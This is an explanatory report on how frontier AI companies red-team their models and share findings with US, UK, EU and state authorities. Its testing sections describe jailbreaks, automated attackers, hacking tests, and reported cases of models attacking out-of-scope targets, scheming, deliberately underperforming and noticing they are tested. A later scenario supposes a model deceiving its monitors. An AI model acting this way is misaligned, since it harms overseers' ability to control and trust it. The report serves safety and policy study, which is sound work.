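# Company Red Teaming and Voluntary Disclosure to Governments: Do They Make Frontier AI Safer?

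## What red teaming of a frontier model involves

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its faults before others do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team their frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, before releasing them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or working with pathogens, and for weaknesses in the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harm or helping with it). They then publish some of their findings and share some with governments, mostly by choice. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about how much this improves safety. Much of the disagreement depends on which harm the testers look for, which version of the model they test, how many days they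 have, and who is allowed to test.

The name "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise that used blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and from the 1980s the US National Security Agency had such teams attack classified computer systems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice into AI, where hardly anyone without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They criticize AI companies for mostly testing models that are already built, whereas the older exercise questioned a plan from its conception, including whether to go ahead at all.

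Companies use the term "red teaming" loosely, and it overlaps with benchmarking, capability evaluation and audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare many models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, insists that red teaming is a different activity because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can uncover new harms. For instance, outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built a repeatable test for this behavior, so a red-team finding can become a benchmark.

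A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red teaming by purpose. In what it calls "probing", specialists try a model on problems from their own field and score its usefulness, whereas red teamers stress-test particular safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses "expert red teaming" more broadly, for sessions that examine abilities and safeguards together.

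In an audit, an outsider checks a company's claims or procedures against some standard. The nearest thing in OpenAI's account is a review of its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as the company could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI had outsiders examine its procedure and results and recommend changes, some of which it adopted. Nobody certifies a model as safe after this kind of testing or review. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for that in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before March 2025.

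### One hacking exercise, three questions

Testers often use capture the flag, a contest format from hacking. They hide a short string of text, the flag, in a target computer system and tell the model to retrieve it. Software around the model lets it run commands, read the output and try again. The model succeeds if it returns the right string, so a program can score the run without a human reading it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what companies report, lists web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) among the usual categories. It also lists cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an entire operation.

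Testers can use this format to ask what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody directs it to do harm. The fullest recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which the company published with the model on 3 September 2026.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, an academic collection of 869 challenges. In each, the model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. OpenAI counted a success only if the model retrieved the flag and a second AI system confirmed that it had used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on a harder collection based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the top tier. OpenAI has retired its older capture-the-flag test because its models had become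 too capable for it.

Testers check the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get the model to hack anyway. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many different requests is a universal jailbreak. In these tests, a working exploit counts against the safeguards. Jailbreaks reported in earlier testing produced no qualifying exploit from Astra on ExploitBench, a similar set of challenges. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help develop exploits. The company says it then added mitigations.

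To test undirected behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, which was outside the model's task but easier to reach. The instructions did not mention this flag. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it captured the legitimate flag in 1.3% of runs. UK AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Two reasonable tests of whether Astra stays within bounds thus gave violation rates of zero and 12%. OpenAI warns against reading much into the zero, and the 12% is also hard to interpret because Astra often considered in its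 reasoning that UK AISI's setting might be simulated.

### Choosing the harm and the model version

A red-teaming exercise begins with a choice of which risks to examine. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the potential harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because teams that start with a favourite attack tend to produce findings with little real-world relevance. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, pair each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. Nobody can safely test those outcomes directly, so a capture-the-flag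 challenge stands in for one of the steps leading to them.

The company decides which harms its red teams look for. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they see the early results, and that outsiders may then broaden or refine them. A harm that neither group identifies may go untested. OpenAI put the natural sciences, hacking and power-seeking behaviour near the top of its priorities for GPT-4, but gave more weight to misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names weapons of mass destruction, hacking, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as four domains of severe risk. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that pursue aims of their own.

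The company next decides which version of the model to give testers. A frontier model changes a lot between the end of its basic training and its release, and Ahmad and colleagues describe what testers gain and lose at each stage.

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, no safeguards | First signs of new abilities, in time to shape later training | Abilities that later training adds; anything about the product's safeguards |
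| Pre-release model, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Filters and monitoring around the model |
| Pre-release model with its surrounding filters | How the layers work together | Enforcement against suspicious accounts |
| Released product | Everything a real user would meet | The chance to find a fault before users do |

For capability tests, developers also train a "helpful-only" version of the model to answer any request, however harmful. Without it, testers can mistake a refusal for ignorance. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. Astra scored 63%, well under the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Whether the result crossed the warning line therefore depended on how OpenAI counted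 refusals.

Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Readers can learn little from a test of Fable's filters about what a Mythos user could do.

### Recruiting the testers

Some companies have their own red teams. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Company staff have the most access to the systems they test. OpenAI's internal red teamers could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the confidential policies behind the safeguards. An ordinary attacker would have neither, so staff can quickly find problems that might take an outsider much longer to find.

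Contracted experts bring knowledge that the company lacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe choosing them by profession, language, location and other traits to suit the product, then giving them instructions, access to the model and a set format for recording findings. The instructions can be open-ended or limited to particular scenarios. OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms to look for jailbreaks in Astra and gave them "grey-box" access, which is a partial view inside the system. Through a special connection, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This lets a tester probe a weak layer methodically instead of guessing.

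Independent assessors bring their own tests and reach their own conclusions, within terms the company sets. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November 2025, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI checks their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. OpenAI offers all assessors payment that doesn't depend on their results, though some decline it.

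The time testers have with a model may matter more than any clause in their contract. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in about half of the samples. Such evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

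UK AISI has published a list of what it needs from developers: a helpful-only model alongside the one due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's engineers. It would also like assurances that the company will not log its tests, since a developer that has seen the tests could train the model for them. It reported having limited time to test Astra, and it did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent. OpenAI also works with UK AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

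Members of the public are the largest group of red teamers and have the least access to the model. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. Companies also run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic held one for Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak.

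### Attack, grading and repair

In manual red teaming, a person writes inputs, studies the replies and adapts. In automated red teaming, another AI model does this thousands of times. OpenAI combines the two methods. People find a promising weakness, and software generates variations on it. Microsoft's team has also moved from working manually to using PyRIT, its free toolkit, for support. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to decide which risks matter and to design attacks on a whole product. They have also found that simple handmade attacks often do as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

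Automated red teaming has grown very large. One measured portion of OpenAI's work on Astra used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not including the computing used by the attacking models. Anthropic gave its automated attacker up to 400 turns against Fable 5 and let it "rewind" whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

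Human red teaming is slower than automated testing. UK AISI's plan has three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a fuller examination with some expert red teaming that takes one to two weeks, and intensive expert work that can last several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. A company that gives testers only a few days in effect limits them to the automated tests.

Results are usually hard to grade unless the task has a clear measure of success, such as capturing a flag. For written answers, UK AISI has experts draw up a marking scheme, has another AI model apply it, and checks that model's marks against those of human experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust such automatic graders to spot hate speech but not to judge specialised material in medicine, hacking or weapons. Jailbreaks need a separate scale, because some unlock only a little prohibited help and others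 leave the model too muddled to be useful. OpenAI first assesses how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks, then uses ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's skill remains. The four private firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met these criteria, which does not mean they found no jailbreaks at all.

Red teamers sometimes find model behavior that breaks none of the company's existing rules. Ahmad and colleagues note that the company must then decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave.

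Red teams usually leave repairs to others. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. The company repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, since a fix can create a new vulnerability. The final check is a regression test, in which the team reruns old attacks to see whether any has started to work. Findings also carry over to later models. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from its automated searches to strengthen the safeguards of GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming is only a performance unless problems are tracked and fixed and the fixes are verified. Other critics express this worry more bluntly, using the term "security theater".

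### The release decision and the system card

Companies use test results to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met this definition. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at this level, including inside the company, but does not forbid release. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, so the whole process was the company's own assessment of its model's risk.

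The thresholds are precise numbers, but they rest on uncertain judgments. OpenAI set the warning line at 0.60 for a new test of whether a model can predict the effects of changes to a protein. It chose that number after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice difficult and preliminary. Astra scored 0.40. Anthropic also acknowledged uncertainty in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, where it described one of its risk conclusions as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

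The system card is the public record of this work. Astra's card covers the model's training data in a few lines, then describes at length its refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, honesty with users, undirected behaviour and how well monitors can follow its reasoning. It then reports the tests for dangerous capabilities, describes the safeguards and summarises what outside assessors found. A change log at the top records later corrections. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on how the company reached its release decision. It also reports uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task. Anthropic's cards are long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, lists the card for those models at more than 200 pages.

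Google DeepMind's model cards can be brief, and the company publishes its assessment of severe risks separately. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for how the company evaluates the model. The safety results in the 3.7 card come from automated tests, not from human evaluation or red teaming. Under its own rules, the company brings in outside parties "where required or appropriate", so it largely decides when to involve them.

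Where the law does not settle the matter, the developer also decides what goes into a card and when to publish it. OpenAI calls the safeguards chapter of Astra's card a summary of its internal report, without details that could help attackers. That is a sensible reason to leave things out, but readers cannot check how far it explains each omission. Timing can matter as much as content. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, with the model already in use, Google had still not published one.

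## How test findings reach governments

Governments see a system card at the same time as everyone else. Officials who want to know sooner, or in more detail, can test the model themselves or get the company to tell them what its own testers found. The voluntary arrangements in the United States and Britain mostly give officials access to the model, while the laws of California, New York and the European Union mostly require companies to write reports. Officials who have only the model may miss a fault that the company's red team has already found. If they have only a report, they depend on what the company put in it.

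### Models for CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign formal testing agreements with the US government. They signed with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under each company's memorandum of understanding, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

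Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had a new name and new instructions from the Secretary of Commerce, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect them. The 2024 agreements were about safety research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the purposes of the current agreements as voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and the state of international competition. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total also includes tests of models already in public use, and NIST does not give a breakdown.

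Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. These models are suitable for testing capabilities but not for testing the safeguards on the public product.

Other parts of the government can also see the results. CAISI convenes the TRAINS group (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members regularly give feedback on the evaluations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the founding members were the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. In May 2026, NIST put the number of agencies at more than 10. Evaluators from across the government may also take part in the testing, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. A company that gives its model to a civilian standards body can therefore expect defence and intelligence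 staff to see the results.

Neither announcement includes a deadline for handing over a model, a minimum testing period, or a requirement that the company share what its own red team found. NIST says the agreements support "information-sharing" but gives no details. CAISI can advise a company and inform other agencies, but the announced terms give it no power to delay a release. Still, in September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after CAISI, working with the UK AISI, identified problems in their systems.

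Companies can also stay out of the government's voluntary review. Meta had not joined by 24 June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging it to do so. Officials have told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carries out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

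### Access for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to models, as no British law entitles it to that access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These memoranda record what each side intends to do and are not normally legally binding.

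The institute has to agree with each company on which versions it gets, how long it has them, and which parts of its work the company may see. Its published list of needs contains only requests, and it had limited time with Astra.

The institute reports its findings first to the developer, which may summarise them in its system card, as OpenAI did for Astra. The institute also publishes some results itself, but it committed in early 2024 to withholding proprietary, sensitive and national-security information and to keeping the details of its methods confidential. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. If it finds a serious fault and the company releases the model anyway, it can tell ministers or the public, within the limits of what it has agreed to keep confidential.

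The two institutes have worked together since 2024, so a fault that one finds can reach the other's government. This has become less certain since the United States introduced its own rules for sharing the most capable models.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft would have asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before publication. The White House dropped that request after industry complained.

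The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to create a voluntary framework for companies to share such models with the government.

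The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law firm Ropes & Gray draws attention to this choice in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. The benchmark covers only hacking. Companies also test whether models help with biological weapons or act against instructions, but the order sets up no equivalent process for either.

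The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense (2026) describes this as the one part of the system that companies can't opt out of. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as objecting that the designation rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Koopman is right that a company has no say in the result, and the order creates no right of appeal. But the order also gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so until a model is on the market, the agency largely depends on the developer to submit it.

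A developer that takes part can do three things under the framework:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

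The order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes them as days before release. They are also a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days would still be within the order's terms. Apollo's three days with Astra show how little testers can conclude from such a short period.

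Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. The order does not call for companies to share their own red-team results.

A separate part of the order covers flaws in other people's software. It directed the Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The deadline was 2 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If a red team's model discovers an unknown flaw in a web browser, the company would report it to the clearinghouse but would not have to disclose anything about the model's safeguards.

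### The framework and its use

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to an official quoted on 3 August in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went over it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies in the process would see the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question directly concerns the UK AISI. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the British government did not reply and the EU declined to comment.

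Outsiders therefore know the order's outline but not what a company must tell the government during the access period, who may see the model, how long the government may keep its results, or what happens when testers find something alarming. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day window together form a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

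The order says its model-sharing section must not be read as creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used other legal powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this removed the public's access to both. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure more narrowly, as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

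On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, says these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The evidence is limited to one use of compulsion and one request that a company accepted. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, also wrote the Lawfare piece on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent. He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, a company deciding whether to show officials an alarming test result now knows that officials can do more than advise.

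A later agreement between Trump and six AI companies, also voluntary, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### State reporting laws

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the threshold depends on computing rather than ability, a company that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing may fall outside the law.

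A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

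The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

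Developers privately send two kinds of information to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

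Most such incidents involve harm that has already happened: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of what a red team finds therefore falls outside the definition.

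The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the danger to trade secrets and security. It cannot block a model's release. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

New York is due to become the second state to receive safety incident reports when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later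 ones.

The federal government may challenge these laws. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that an executive order of December 2025 directs the Attorney General to sue states over AI rules that the Attorney General considers unconstitutional. The order does not suspend any state law; that would take a court or Congress.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires red teaming. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. These duties began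 on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission can learn of a model well before its release. The notification does not have to include any red-teaming findings.

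Companies report their test findings later, in a document that the EU's Code of Practice describes. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

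Under the safety chapter, the company prepares a Model Report with its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company first sends an interim version.

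The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For example, an American company that learned its model's score on the NSA's classified benchmark would presumably have to leave the score out.

The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights; ten days for a death; and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

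The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any recipient here. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Officials must protect trade secrets. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before release and can put the model on the market the day it delivers the report.

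| Channel | Who receives what | When | Confidentiality | Required? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other federal testers: models, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release; no announced deadline | Detailed terms not in NIST's announcements; classified testing possible | No | Test, advise the company, inform other agencies |
| UK AISI access | UK AISI: models, on terms that each company agrees | Usually shortly before release | Company secrets and security details stay private | No | Test, advise the company, publish some results |
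| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies: covered frontier models | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified benchmark; unpublished framework | No, though a company cannot contest the designation | Designate the model and help choose partners |
| California SB 53 | The public: risk summaries. Emergency Services: incidents and internal-use summaries | By deployment; 15 days for incidents; usually every three months for internal use | Public reports allow redactions; reports to the state are exempt from records requests | Yes | Pass reports on; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
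| New York RAISE Act | State authorities: safety incidents | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | Safety information partly public | From 1 January 2027 | Oversee developers and seek penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office: Model Report and serious incidents | By market release, or up to 15 business days later; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Officials must protect trade secrets | Yes, though the Code is one way to comply | Demand documents, test, restrict, recall, fine |

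### A weakness found two weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in the United States, Britain and the EU on 15 December 2026. On 1 December its red team finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on real software. The company has signed every voluntary agreement open to it, and its model exceeds every legal threshold. None of the three laws would require it to tell a government about the jailbreak before release day.

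CAISI may already have the model. If it has the version without safeguards, its testers cannot find the jailbreak, because there are no safeguards to bypass. They would learn of it from the company. The company's engineers may well be in touch with them every week, but the announced terms do not require anyone to mention the jailbreak. Once CAISI knows, members of TRAINS could know too.

The UK AISI asks for the release version as well as a helpful-only one, so it has a better chance of finding the weakness independently. It could also check the repair. The middle tier of its testing takes one to two weeks, which would just fit before the release if the company contacted the institute on the first day. An intensive expert attack on the repaired safeguards can take several weeks, and the company would have to postpone the release to allow time for it.

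The NSA might learn nothing new, because the order describes its benchmark as a measure of how well a model hacks, and a jailbreak makes that skill available to more people without improving it. The access period may also be over by 1 December, if the company has already given the model to trusted partners. Officials who did hear of the problem could ask for a limited launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's experience in June would give the company a reason to agree. The software flaws that the model exploited could go to the clearinghouse, whose members might fix them without learning how the red team jailbroke it.

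Under California law, the jailbreak is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and a person defeated the safeguards. The company must publish its transparency report by 15 December, but it could argue that the report need not include the weakness. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers hacking only when a model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight, and this jailbreak helps a human attacker.

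Suppose instead that on 1 December the company discovers that the model has been deceiving its monitors during ordinary internal work, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That does count as an incident. The 15-day limit would run out on 16 December, the day after the public release. The 72-hour limit in New York's law would run out long before the release, but that law does not apply until January.

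The AI Office would receive the Model Report on 15 December or, if the company used the extra time, an interim report around then and the full one in January. If the jailbreak still worked, the company would have to take it into account when judging whether the risk was acceptable. If engineers had fixed it, the company might report only how the fixed version performed. If the company cancelled the release because of its red team's findings, it would not have to produce either the Model Report or California's public transparency report. If its staff kept using the model, the company would still have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

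## Three views of what voluntary testing achieves

People disagree about what AI companies achieve by attacking their own models, though hardly anyone argues that they should stop. Many officials and companies say that voluntary cooperation lowers risk, and some of them say that compulsion would be less effective. Others find the testing useful but would trust its results only if independent bodies could check them and companies had to disclose the key facts. Some academics and advocates think the testing mainly provides reputational assurance, meaning that people trust a company because they see it test and report, whether or not risk has fallen. A few participants are hard to place, such as OpenAI, which has defended voluntary arrangements and also asked Congress for compulsory ones.

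### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would red-team their models before release. A year later, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called such promises a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a possible rule worked before enacting it. NIST likewise says that CAISI's current agreements are flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI.

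This argument has some merit. California's legislature would have to amend its law to change the computing threshold, whereas CAISI renegotiated its first agreements in less than two years. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the federal framework before its 60-day deadline.

A willing company can also show testers more than a statute is likely to specify. For the outside assessments of GPT-5, OpenAI gave assessors early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own test results. It agreed not to retain assessors' data where they needed this. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI says let them identify cases of scheming or deliberate underperformance that the model's answers alone might not have revealed.

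OpenAI ties this access to confidentiality and says that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share private information. During the gpt-oss review, the outsiders had access to records of the company's own test runs for several weeks, and OpenAI later published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Executive Order 14409 offers companies a similar bargain. The reasoning is that engineers will describe a weakness more frankly if attackers and competitors cannot read the description. That is plausible but hard to test, because confidentiality also hides the times when a company kept quiet.

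Some tests need knowledge that companies don't have. When Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not carry out national-security evaluations alone and that the work required "close collaboration between industry and governments with deep technical and security expertise", according to Cybersecurity Dive. She added that Microsoft would use what it learned when designing and testing its products. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, says the center contributes independent and rigorous measurement, which the agreements allow it to do on a larger scale.

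None of this shows that cooperation has to stay voluntary. That claim comes mainly from the Trump administration's political leaders, who think compulsion would itself do damage. The White House order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It is also meant to get the most secure technology into use quickly. On this reasoning, a rule that delays a model also delays the defenders who would use it to find and repair flaws. When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly that "for far too long, censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

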